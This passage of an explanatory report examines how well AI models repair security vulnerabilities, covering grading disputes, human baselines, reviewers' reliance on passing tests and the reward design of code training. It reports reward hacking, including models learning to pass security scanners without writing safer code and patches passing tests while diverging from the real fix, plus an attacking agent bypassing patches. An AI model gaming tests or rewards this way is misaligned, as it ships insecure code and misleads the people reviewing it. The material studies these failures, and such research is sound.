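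Trail of Bits also criticised the instructions. Agents that received an exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders marked them down for vulnerable paths the exploit had not used. This is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of what the models can do, since they might have found the other paths if asked to keep looking. Still, an automated system that accepts a patch as soon as the exploit fails gives an agent much the same instruction, so the study shows what can go wrong in such a system.

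The choice of vulnerabilities is a larger source of uncertainty. Clean-fix rates ranged from 3% to 60% across the six vulnerabilities, and Trail of Bits calculated a standard error of about nine percentage points for the average rate. Even if the six were a random sample of complex vulnerabilities, which they weren't, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 3% to 49%. Writing thousands more patches for the same six would not narrow that interval much.

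### How accurate the graders were

Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer who had already criticised 1Password on other matters, attacked the study's grading in *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026). He objected that the models under test had graded their own patches and each other's, so the graders could also miss a flaw that both models tend to overlook. 1Password's paper confirms that it used this grading method.

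He also wrote that the models grading the patches were wrong one time in three, because their grades matched human reviewers' grades in only 65.9% of the cases reviewed. This overstates the problem, because 65.9% is the rate of exact agreement on all five outcomes. On whether a patch had fixed the original flaw, the models agreed with the reviewers 87.7% of the time, according to Trail of Bits' summary of the same results. The figures also describe models grading their own patches, whereas the headline result averages both models' grades. But the two models chose different outcomes for 36.8% of the patches.

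The clearest grading failure involved the Linux vulnerability. The maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, a mistake of one position in a count, which they corrected in the next commit. The graders used the first version as their reference. Mierczuk and colleagues later compared the patches with the corrected code and found that 248 of them repeated the error, which the graders had caught in only 24.

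The Chrome vulnerability was a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The graders accepted many patches that only moved the error into a callback. Ottenheimer reports that about 40% of the patches with the right overall design had this fault.

These mistakes made the models look better than they were. If the graders had counted all 224 of the missed Linux patches as clean, correcting those grades would lower the clean-fix rate from 26.0% to about 22% and raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. Trail of Bits also found errors in the other direction, with 8% of the ActiveMQ grades penalising a change in behaviour that the fix was supposed to make. ActiveMQ accounts for only about a sixth of the data, so these errors could have lowered the overall clean-fix rate by little more than one point. The known grading errors therefore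 don't support the view that the 26% was too low.

Ottenheimer calls the report disinformation. He is right that the paper kept 26.0% as its headline figure after documenting these faults, and that 1Password's summary left them out. But the researchers found and published the faults themselves, along with the patches, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to deceive. Hussain found other signs of carelessness, including arithmetic errors and a claim that very little prior work existed, made without citing Meta's AutoPatchBench. The paper also called comments from three people in the industry "peer review".

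### The missing human baseline

The study did not test human developers on the same repairs. The paper suggests that developers would have a good chance of noticing wrong guidance, but Ottenheimer points out that this is only the authors' impression. He notes that the two human fixes the paper examined, for Linux and freenginx, were both faulty at first. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that these repairs were hard for experts too.

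In a larger comparison from its consulting work, Trail of Bits found that clients' first fixes did not fully resolve 283 (12.5%) of 2,265 vulnerabilities. The developers knew their own code, had detailed reports and expected a review. The true rate may be higher, because clients sometimes corrected a mistake after an informal conversation, before the formal review. The vulnerabilities weren't selected for complexity, so the difference between 12.5% and 1Password's 53.9% doesn't show how much worse the models are. Trail of Bits says a direct comparison would require the same tasks and conditions.

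Patch the Planet shows how agents perform with expert help. By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 pull requests and merged 126 of them. Trail of Bits saw no security-related revision before the merge in 91 of the 126. Maintainers explicitly rejected only four pull requests on technical grounds and closed most of the other unmerged ones because different work had replaced them or because of policy or scope. But a merged patch isn't necessarily correct, and engineers had checked these patches before submitting them. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an agent would achieve alone.

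### 1Password's reply and the OpenSSF's advice

1Password updated its summary on 26 October, without Hoodlet's involvement. Ottenheimer had complained that the original title did not mention that the vulnerabilities were complex, and the new title does. 1Password kept the 26.0% figure but explained that it includes prompts of mixed accuracy. It defends the default settings, cost limits and wrong guidance as constraints a developer could plausibly face, but concedes that they may have made the agents perform worse. It proposes testing next whether stronger checks would produce better patches.

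The update also describes the original hypothesis differently. In the paper, the researchers predicted that the models would fail or add a vulnerability more than 30% of the time. According to the summary, they expected a success rate above 67%. The results support the first prediction and contradict the second.

Anthropic told 1Password that generating patches had become easier than verifying them. It recommended checking patches by running the program instead of only inspecting the code, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now.

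The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, gives developers similar advice. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler tells them not to presume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. He cites both sides of the dispute and calls the 86% "far too generous" as a measure of full repairs. He thinks that AI can be especially good at fixes to one line or a few neighbouring lines once someone has told it what to fix, but that it has more trouble with complex flaws, where a patch may cover only a special case, add a vulnerability or disrupt the program's normal operation.

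Wheeler also repeats the paper's argument that someone who understands a complex vulnerability well enough to judge a patch often understands it well enough to write one. In the study, an attempt cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation. At a clean-fix rate of 26%, each clean fix cost roughly $10, excluding the cost of having an expert work out which of about four patches is the good one.

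## When reviewers and training rely on the test result

An expert picking the one good patch out of four may start with the test results, and a less experienced reviewer may rely on them alone. Companies that train coding models also reward the models for code that passes tests. If the tests miss a vulnerability, a reviewer can therefore miss it too, and training can teach the model to write more code with similar vulnerabilities.

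### Developers who repair code with a model's help

Biolo and colleagues designed an experiment to find out whether a model's help leads developers to submit more "fake fixes", patches that pass the functional tests but fail a security test. In June 2026 they published the plan and the results of a small pilot.

In the pilot, eight PhD students each repaired four short Python programs from open-source projects, two by hand and two with GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model. For each program, one group of students worked by hand and another used the model. The students had 20 minutes per program and had to find the flaw themselves. They could run a set of visible tests, including tests for the documented exploit, as often as they liked. After they submitted a patch, hidden tests checked it against other attacks.

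| Result | By hand (of 16) | With the model (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Also passed all the security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Worked but insecure | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

The researchers had predicted more fake fixes with the model, but both came from students working by hand. This is weak evidence, because two fake fixes distributed at random among the 32 attempts would both be in the manual group about one time in four. In addition, seven of the eight failures with the model were timeouts, which can't be used to measure how well people judge a finished patch.

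More worrying, the students said they knew little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved and trusted the model's output with little checking. Some noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass. The main experiment is meant to include 60 freelance developers, who will have 30 minutes per program and a choice of models.

Earlier experiments summarised by Biolo and colleagues had mixed results on whether assistants make new code less secure. Perry and colleagues (2023) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found only marginal differences on a task in C. In 2025, Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, an insecure way to protect passwords, and found that warnings didn't overcome their reliance on it.

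### Whether reviewers notice an insecure change

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined 675 security-related changes that coding agents proposed to open-source projects. They ran the static analyser Semgrep on each project before and after the change. According to counts calculated from their percentages, Semgrep found a new weakness in 51 of the 354 changes that maintainers merged (14%) and in 29 of the 219 that they closed without merging (13%).

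Review therefore did almost nothing to filter out the changes that Semgrep flagged. However, about half of Semgrep's warnings were false in Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison. Many of the warnings here may also have been false, which would hide some of the reviewers' skill. Maintainers also closed many changes for other reasons, such as inactivity. The scans looked only for new weaknesses, so they don't show how often maintainers merged a fix that left the original vulnerability open.

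Developers may not think about security at all while they work with an AI assistant. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professionals about security and then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini CLI. Most did not address security during the task, even though the interview had just raised it.

An automated reviewer may not help much either. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested Copilot's review feature on code with known vulnerabilities. The feature frequently missed serious flaws such as SQL injection, and most of its comments were about minor issues such as style and typos.

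Even careful human reviewers often disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an earlier study of ordinary bug fixes, in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches. All five agreed on only 118 (62%). These developers didn't maintain the projects, so they may have had different ideas of what the programs should do.

None of these studies isolates the effect of passing tests on reviewers. To measure it, researchers could show the same insecure patch to two groups, tell only one that the tests had passed, and compare approval rates.

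### When passing the tests earns the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a task and a program scores each one. Training then adjusts the model to produce high-scoring solutions more often. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution's score with the average score of the solutions to the same task.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions and gets 1 point for each that passes the functional tests. Three work and are secure, five work but are insecure, and two are broken. The average score is 0.8, so the eight working solutions are 0.2 above average and the broken ones are 0.8 below it. Training makes the working solutions more common but gives the secure ones no advantage over the insecure ones. If the broken solutions disappear and the others keep their proportions, the insecure share of the model's output rises from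 50% to 62.5%, and the secure share from 30% to 37.5%. Once every solution passes, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from the task, even if every solution is insecure.

The incentive is worse when security requires extra checks, because each check could break a feature. If a quick, insecure approach passes the tests 95% of the time and a careful one passes 80% of the time, their average rewards are 0.95 and 0.80. Training then pushes the model towards the insecure approach.

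Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, with functional tests as the only reward. They used a static detector that they had built themselves to judge security. The results for the largest version, with 7 billion parameters, were:

| Tasks | Working programs | Judged secure | Both | Insecure share of working programs |
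|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, before training | 30% | 39% | 11% | 63% |
| SecCodePLT+, after training | 78% | 35% | 29% | 63% |
| SafeSQL, before training | 65% | 88% | 59% | 9% |
| SafeSQL, after training | 87% | 6% | 4% | 96% |

On SecCodePLT+, which covers 17 types of weakness, the model wrote far more working programs, but the insecure share of them didn't change, much as in the example with ten solutions. On SafeSQL, a set of database tasks, security fell sharply, possibly because a query pasted together from text is easier to get working than one that passes the user's values separately. In both smaller versions of the model, the insecure share of working programs rose on both sets of tasks.

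The detector may have flagged some safe programs, because Yao and colleagues designed it to miss as few unsafe ones as possible. But this model had never trained against the detector, so its training did not reward it for fooling the detector or for writing code that set it off.

Tests can also reward incorrect code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 agent runs from one model's training data. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using another model to inspect solutions that passed, and giving no reward to those it classed as cheating. The inspecting model would probably not penalise an honest solution with a security flaw, since the solution follows the task instructions.

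### Adding security to the reward

Yao and colleagues' own method, REAL, adds the detector's verdict to the reward:

r = α × r_security + (1 − α) × r_function

Here r_function is the share of functional tests passed, and r_security is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how much security counts. A program that can't run gets −1.

With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote working programs for 76% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks. Its programs were both working and secure for 62% of the tasks, compared with 29% after training on functional tests alone. On SafeSQL, the figure was 86%. Adding security to the reward reduced functionality only slightly. The functional part of the reward is essential, because in early experiments that rewarded only security, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments.

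However, the same detector supplied the reward and graded the trained model. This can go wrong, as in an invented example that gives function and security equal weight and adds an insecure version of the quick program that the detector misses.

| Solution | Passes functional tests | Passes the detector | Functional reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and insecure | 95% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.475 |
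| Careful and secure | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Quick, insecure and undetected | 95% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.975 |

The combined reward is higher for a careful program than for an ordinary quick one, but it is highest for a program with an undetected flaw. If the model ever writes such a program, training will make it more likely to write others.

Some of REAL's improvement was genuine. In one SafeSQL task, the model began by pasting the user's input into the query and later learned to pass it separately, which is the standard defence. We can't tell from the study how much of the rest was genuine. Yao and colleagues also tried using security tests as the reward instead of the detector and got worse results, but they scored those models with the detector too, which favoured the models trained on it.

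### Rewards checked with other tests

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) checked this independently in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They trained models with REAL's detector and with SecCodePRM, a model that scores code for security, and compared these with their own method, FALCON, which attacks each program and inspects what happens.

All the rewards gave half the weight to functional tests. The models then wrote programs for 164 tasks they had not trained on, and these programs were tested with functional and security tests that none of the rewards had used. The table shows the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

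| Security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON with either of the others | 52.0% to 57.3% | 70.9% to 77.3% |

With the smaller model, the REAL and SecCodePRM rewards kept rising during training while the results on the separate tests eventually fell. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a model can learn to pass a scanner's checks without writing better code. Combining the two rewards didn't help, but adding FALCON to either one did, so a scanner can still be useful when training also tests the code with attacks.

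FALCON had some advantages in this comparison. Its developers ran all the training, and the final tests, like FALCON, ran the programs rather than scanning them.

Le, Jang and colleagues saw a similar effect without any training. They had GPT-5.4 mini revise its programs over five rounds, with feedback from different judges, and then graded the programs with CWEval's own tests. When another model judged the source code, the share it rated secure rose by 16 points, but the share that passed CWEval's functional and security tests didn't rise. CodeQL's feedback raised the passing share by 6.7 points and FALCON's by 25.2, so feedback from a scanner can lead to real improvement.

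Few other training studies have such a clear separation between reward and judge. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a model to detect vulnerabilities and used its verdicts as the reward. They had no functional tests for their training tasks, so they rewarded programs that resembled the model's original answer:

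r = r_format + r_security + r_length + r_security × r_length × (1 + r_structure)

The security term is 2 if the detector model judges the code secure and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the code is about as long as the original and negative if it is much shorter, down to −2. The structure term measures similarity from 0 to 1, and the format term is 1 for a properly marked block of code. A program of similar length that is judged secure and has a structure score of 0.8 scores 7.6 points. A program of similar length that is judged insecure scores 2, and an empty program scores −3.

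Wu, Du and colleagues then tested the models on benchmarks not used in the reward. They report a relative gain of about 10% in secure, working code, which is an absolute gain of only two to three and a half points. On CWEval, which tests code by running it, the combined score rose from 32.9% to 34.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 30.4% to 34.3% for the 3-billion one, but fell from 19.0% to 18.1% for Meta's CodeLlama. CWEval has 119 tasks, so a one-point change is a difference of little more than one program.

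Other results are weaker evidence of real security. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) included the scanner Bandit in its reward, but Bandit flagged none of the programs in the small evaluation, so the experiment couldn't show whether the security term had helped. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved a model's standing instructions instead of retraining it. This reduced vulnerabilities by up to 48%, but the study used Semgrep both to choose the instructions and to measure the main result.

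### Training against a fixed exploit

A reward based on attacks can fail in the same way as one based on a scanner if the attacks never change. FALCON's developers wrote several attack scripts per task and, to save time, reused them throughout training. They acknowledge that this may encourage a model to specialise in stopping those scripts, and suggest replacing them periodically.

Le, Jang and colleagues' results don't show how much the trained model specialised, because the final tests did not include new attacks designed to get past its defences. The reward also treated a program as secure when no attack produced usable evidence. The researchers chose this rule to avoid punishing correct code, but it lets a model earn full marks for code with a flaw that the attack scripts can't reach.

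There is even less evidence about training models to repair existing vulnerabilities. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, found that reliable results from running the code are often unavailable for this task, so researchers reward similarity to a reference patch or use a learned judge. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) also computes its reward without running code, and tries to give credit to patches that do the same thing as the reference but are written differently. None of these studies trained a model to stop one known exploit per vulnerability and then tested its patches against new variants, so they can't show how often a model trained this way would learn to block only the known exploit.

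## Why functional tests say so little about a security fix

A vulnerable program usually passes its functional tests before anyone tries to repair it, and if it does, a patch that only adds a comment will pass them too. Blocking even one known exploit, by contrast, requires a model to change how the program behaves.

### Tests that the vulnerable program already passes

Ordinary bug repair usually starts with a visible failure. A user complains that a date appears in the wrong format, and a developer writes a test that fails until someone corrects the code. In SWE-bench, for example, each task has at least one test that fails before the developers' change and passes after it, so an empty patch cannot pass. A security flaw often prompts no such complaint, because the program does everything its users want. Someone has to learn of the flaw and then write a test that fails on the unpatched code,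 either an exploit test or a maintainers' fix test.

What a pass tells us depends on how often insecure patches pass too. Let s be the share of patches that are secure, a the share of secure patches that pass the tests, and b the share of insecure patches that pass. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a patch is secure, given that it passed, is

P(secure | pass) = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose 40 of 100 patches are secure and 38 of those (95%) pass the functional tests. If 54 of the 60 insecure patches (90%) also pass, 38 of the 92 passing patches are secure, so passing raises the chance that a patch is secure from 40% to only 41%. If only 6 of the insecure patches (10%) pass, the chance rises to 86% (38 of 44). When secure and insecure patches pass at the same rate, a pass is no evidence that a patch is secure.

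The published counts are enough to calculate a and b for two of the repair experiments. This table counts a repair from Pearce and colleagues as secure if CodeQL found nothing, and a repair from Al-Maamari as secure if the exploit failed. It leaves out patches that didn't produce a valid program.

| Patches | Secure before testing (s) | Secure patches that pass (a) | Insecure patches that pass (b) | Secure among those that pass |
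|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, C string | 4.6% | 48% | 93% | 2.5% |
| Pearce and colleagues, SQL injection | 47% | 63% | 77% | 42% |
| Pearce and colleagues, hand-written programs | 70% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Al-Maamari, Java | 29% | 99% | 17% | 71% |

Passing the tests made no difference to the chance that a repair was secure for the hand-written programs, but it roughly halved that chance for the C string because so many of its secure versions were broken.

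The Java patches look like a counterexample because only 17% of the insecure ones passed the functional tests. If the exploit test caused the 47 near misses discussed earlier, that share (b) rises to 41% and the chance that a passing patch is secure falls to 50%, which is still well above 29%. The tests were informative here because many of the insecure patches had also damaged the program.

Functional tests lose much of their power to expose bad security fixes as models get better at leaving the rest of a program intact. In Le and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the old tests on 106 of 112 bugs and the maintainers' fix test on 68. At least 38 of the 44 patches that failed the fix test must have passed the old tests, which puts b at 86% or more. Passing the old tests moved the chance that a patch was right from 61% to between 58% and 64%, depending on how many of the six patches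 that failed the old tests passed the fix test.

Adding an exploit test rules out the empty patch, but functional tests are still needed. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), which evaluates fixes adapted to other versions of a program, reports exploit and functional test results separately because a patch can pass either kind of test and fail the other. Even passing both is not enough, since 42% of the PVBench patches that did so failed the maintainers' fix test.

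### One bad input is enough

A functional test tries one input, whereas the claim that a vulnerability is closed covers every input an attacker could send. If a share p of all inputs triggers the flaw and a tester picks n of them at random, the chance that every test misses it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in a million triggers the flaw, a run of 10,000 random tests will miss it 99% of the time. A tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of triggering it.

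Passing 10,000 random tests implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar inputs cause a failure. This is good evidence of ordinary reliability, because users will mostly send similar inputs. But an attacker can study the source code or the patch, find an input that exploits the vulnerability, and send it every time. Functional tests may be even less likely than random tests to find such an input, because developers choose inputs that they expect the program to handle.

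Fuzzing helps by trying far more inputs. A program that handles 1,000 random inputs a second can process 600,000 in ten minutes, which gives a 45% chance of triggering our one-in-a-million flaw. Many fuzzers do better because they build on inputs that reached new parts of the program. Even so, crashes may remain after a fuzzer stops finding them.

*P2Patch* shows how much testing a patch against a single exploit can miss. One agent patched 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs while another attacked the patches. In 41 cases, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original exploit. Finding one bypass didn't make the next less likely. The success rates over four rounds were 41%, 37%, 53% and 50%, although only eight programs reached the last round. Some of the bypasses may have been the same attack in a different encoding, which the researchers didn't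 check for automatically, but that would matter little to a defender because the attack still worked.

A mathematical proof can cover every input. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But a proof covers only the stated property, under the chosen assumptions. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, imagines a program that downloads data from a trusted website and provably can't leak secrets as long as that data is safe. If an attacker takes over the website, the program may leak secrets even though the proof is still correct.

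### Several routes to the same mistake

Dangerous inputs can often take several routes through a program, so a check on one route may not stop them all. The freenginx flaw had three routes, and the agent's patch closed two. An exploit for one of the three, chosen at random, would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the route left open.

The *P2Patch* researchers measured this problem in LoopRepair, an earlier system that accepts a patch once a single crashing input stops working. They tested its patches against exploits they wrote by hand, all of which the official fixes block. Of the 29 accepted patches they could measure, 10 blocked every exploit, 6 blocked some and 13 blocked none. The researchers were comparing LoopRepair with their own system, but they tested both with the same exploits.

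Giving a model a working exploit can even make its patch narrower. Hutool, a Java library, had a path traversal flaw in its code for unpacking archives. With only a description of the suspect code, a model wrote a patch that blocked four of the five hand-written exploits. When the same model also had a working exploit, it repaired the route that exploit used and blocked one of the five. This was unusual, since across all 101 vulnerabilities, having an exploit slightly improved the average result, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

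Human developers overlook routes too. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies inattention to similar modules as one reason kernel fixes are incomplete. Based on this, the researchers searched for code that resembled the part already fixed and found two more incomplete fixes.

In the Kumushi study, Wang and colleagues describe exploit replay, developers' tests and fuzzing as "complete but not sound", meaning that these checks accept every correct patch but also some wrong ones. The evidence supports the claim that they accept some wrong patches. But a correct security fix can fail an old test, so these checks don't always accept correct patches.

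### Fixes that have to change behaviour

Closing a vulnerability often means refusing something the program used to accept. Suppose a program reads settings files that can create any kind of Python object, and one of its tests loads such a file. A patch that removes this dangerous feature fails the test, while a patch that leaves it in passes. In the formula, this makes b larger than a. If 40% of patches are secure, and the tests are passed by 80% of the secure patches and 95% of the insecure ones, then a patch that passes has only a 36% chance of being secure, down from 40% before testing.

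Nobody knows how often the right fix breaks an old test, partly because of how researchers build benchmarks. SusVibes and PatchBench, for example, use only functional tests that the developers' own fix passes. This makes the scoring fairer but removes any case where such a break occurs.

Functional tests can leave the right behaviour unspecified. PHP's tests didn't cover `range(9.9, '0')`, and 680 of the rejected PVBench patches violated a specification that the old tests didn't cover. The code may not contain the rule either. Saxe describes a medical database whose records should be visible only to doctors who are US citizens, but the program also shows them to nurse practitioners who are US citizens. Someone who wrote tests by observing the program would record the nurses' access as correct, and a patch that removed it would fail those tests.

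### Flaws that never crash

In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from rules that belong to one program. Memory safety is universal, so a sanitizer can detect an overflow in an image viewer or a mail server without information about the program's purpose. "Every voter can only vote once" is a rule for one program. Breaking a program-specific rule may not cause a crash. If a permission check is missing, for example, the page still loads normally.

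Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term logic bug for behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. Anthropic compared four ways of finding such bugs with a model, using 21 that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite, two compression libraries and an image library. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports that when the researchers told the model Mythos 5 which rule the program broke, it found all 21 bugs with informal proofs of correctness and 20 with code review. It found 13 with symbolic execution, which works out what inputs would send a program down each path, and one with fuzzing, using checks it wrote itself.

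When the models were not given the broken rule, code review found 11 bugs and proofs found 8, so a large part of the difficulty was working out what the program was supposed to do. This is mildly encouraging for repair, because a good vulnerability report includes the broken rule and a reviewer can check the patch against it. However, the experiment tested how well models find bugs, not how well they judge patches. The sample was also small, and newer models have memorized some of the bugs.

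One of the new bugs Anthropic found shows why a sanitizer can miss a vulnerability. The Linux kernel can run small programs supplied by users, and its eBPF verifier first checks whether each one is safe. According to Antipov, the verifier wrongly applied a rule about pointers that are never null (zero) to comparisons of only 32 bits. A 64-bit address can have 32 zero bits without being zero, so the rule doesn't hold for those comparisons. The verifier therefore accepted programs that could read memory unsafely, which gave local users a way to gain higher privileges. The bug had existed since 2020. A sanitizer running on the verifier would have reported nothing when the mistake occurred, because the verifier had only returned a wrong result.

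Fuzzing remains useful for other flaws. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the model-based BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. In separate experiments, the potential overlap was about 60%, which still leaves many vulnerabilities that only one tool could find.

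The largest repair benchmarks in C and C++ consist mainly of memory errors, because a sanitizer can check them automatically. Failure rates on these benchmarks are high even though memory errors are the easiest flaws to check. For permission flaws, the best available figure is Al-Maamari's failure rate of seven out of ten, which comes from only four vulnerabilities. Nobody has measured the rate for logic flaws in general on a large sample, so it could be higher or lower than the rate for crashes.

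### What functional tests do catch

Functional tests are still necessary, because without them a patch that deleted the vulnerable feature would count as a fix. In PATCHEVAL, 13% of the patches that stopped the exploit failed functional tests, including the one that broke Prometheus's password checks.

Functional tests also miss a good deal of broken behaviour. In *P2Patch*, GPT-5.6-luna produced 92 patches that blocked the attacking agent's exploits and passed the regression checks. Two reviewers then checked the patches for unintended changes, weakened security code and other faults, and rejected 26 (28%). They rejected only one of the 99 such patches from Claude Haiku 4.5.

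Failing a functional test is a good reason to re-examine a patch, and usually to reject it, but passing is a much weaker reason to accept it because the vulnerable program passed the same tests.

### Incomplete fixes by human developers

These problems apply equally to patches written by people. VulnRepairEval, by Wang and colleagues, cites a case in PyYAML where the fix for CVE-2020-1747 left a hole that became CVE-2020-14343.

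Estimates of how often this happens vary with what people count. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites earlier research in which about 7% of security patches did not fully fix the vulnerability and another 5% introduced a new one. Trail of Bits found that 12.5% of its clients' first fixes were incomplete.

Other figures are based on attacks or bug reports instead of patches. Google's Project Zero tracked 24 exploits in 2020 that attackers had used before a fix existed. CyberScoop reports that more thorough investigation and patching might have prevented one in four of them. MIT Technology Review's *Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws* (2021) describes a series of Microsoft updates in which some fixes failed outright and attackers could get around others by changing a line or two of their code. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys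 vulnerability reports from researchers, told Hurley (2022) that 10% to 20% of its purchases resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. These shares can be much higher than 7% without contradicting it, because attackers and researchers have good reason to study recent patches.

Researchers who deliberately looked for gaps in official fixes reported the highest figure. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities in *P2Patch*, they wrote at least one exploit that still worked after the fix. Some of these exploits call a library function directly, so an attacker may not be able to reach the flaw in a real product. But the researchers traced the history of 23 gaps and found that developers had later closed 14, after a median of just over two years. The other nine were still open in August 2026.

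The longest-lived of the 14 was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. In 2016, its developers added a path check with the same missing slash as the one in GitHub's documentation. The mistake lasted nine and a half years, until someone rediscovered it and it received its own CVE number, CVE-2025-67030.

#### The rise in 2026

In *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, Markovic (2026) describes an analysis by Oren Yomtov of the security company Terra Security. Yomtov searched published CVE records and GitHub's reviewed advisories for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or bypassable. For open-source projects on GitHub, the share of such fixes had been low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026.

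Lists of forbidden inputs were a common weakness. In March 2026, the developers of the webmail program Roundcube tried to fix a flaw that let an attacker make the server contact private addresses. They blocked links to those addresses but missed other ways of writing them, as well as domain names that lead to them. They closed these gaps after three more CVEs, in May, July and August.

The analysis doesn't show who or what wrote the fixes, so it can't establish that patches written by models caused the eightfold rise. The rise could also come from more people checking fixes, with AI tools that make a bypass easier to find, which would increase the number of reports even if the patches were no worse than before. Yomtov suggests that attention explains why fixes for vulnerabilities that attackers had already exploited are reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same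 vendors.

#### How far to blame the models

The record of human-written fixes shows that the weakness lies partly in how people accept patches. An incomplete fix that passes a test suite when a model writes it would also pass if a person had written it. But the record doesn't show that models fix vulnerabilities as well as people do, because the human and model figures come from different repairs.

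Weak tests are also a bigger problem when models write the patches, because models can keep trying. If a model can't repair a vulnerability, but each attempt has a 5% chance of producing an insecure patch that passes, the chance of at least one such patch after 30 attempts is 79%. A person might give up after two or three failures and ask for help, whereas an automated system will submit the first patch that passes. Something like this may have happened with the 59 PVBench vulnerabilities for which every apparent success was false.

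### The cases by oracle

In the main experiments, a stricter check rejected a large share of the patches or programs that a weaker one had accepted. The share was at least 29% in each of the first nine rows below, across several languages and kinds of judge. The last two rows count all attempts, so they measure how often a model succeeded rather than how often a pass was misleading.

| Case | Already passed | Stricter check | Failed it |
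|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, synthetic bugs | Functional tests | CodeQL | 23,935 of 27,623 (87%) |
| Al-Maamari, Java | Functional tests | Exploit | 33 of 112 (29%) |
| BaxBench, new web backends | Functional tests | Exploits | about half |
| SusVibes, new features by Claude 4 Sonnet | Functional tests | Security tests from the later fix | 79% |
| PVBench | Functional tests and exploit | Maintainers' fix test | 1,250 of 2,952 (42%) |
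| AI Cyber Challenge bugs, Claude Code | Functional tests and exploit | Expert review | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| AutoPatchBench, Llama 4 Maverick | Exploit | Fuzzing, then expert review | 68 of 73 (93%) |
| PatchBench, Shen and colleagues | Exploit | Exploit variants, output comparison and unit tests | 886 of 1,948 (45%) |
| *P2Patch* | Exploit | New exploits from an agent | 41 of 99 (41%) |
| VulnRepairEval's best model, Wang and colleagues | Nothing | Exploit | 18 of 23 (78%) |
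| 1Password, Mierczuk and colleagues | Nothing | Models comparing the patch with the official fix | 53.9% of 6,080 |

An average of these rates would be meaningless. Across the seven repair experiments that started from accepted patches, the pooled failure rate is 80%, but 84% of the patches come from Pearce and colleagues, who used models from 2021 to repair two kinds of small program. Giving each experiment equal weight lowers the rate to 54%, but then AutoPatchBench's 73 patches count as much as PVBench's 2,952.

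Even the rates that look alike measure different things. PVBench's 42% is close to the 41% from *P2Patch*, but every failure in *P2Patch* is a patch that an agent bypassed with a working exploit. More than half of PVBench's failures are patches that violate the program's specification, and many of these may have removed the vulnerability. PatchBench's 45% combines both kinds of failure, and only 21% of its exploit-stopping patches still crashed on a variant. The 21% comes from ten-minute fuzzing runs on flaws chosen because they were hard to locate, so it can't be compared directly with the *P2Patch* result either.
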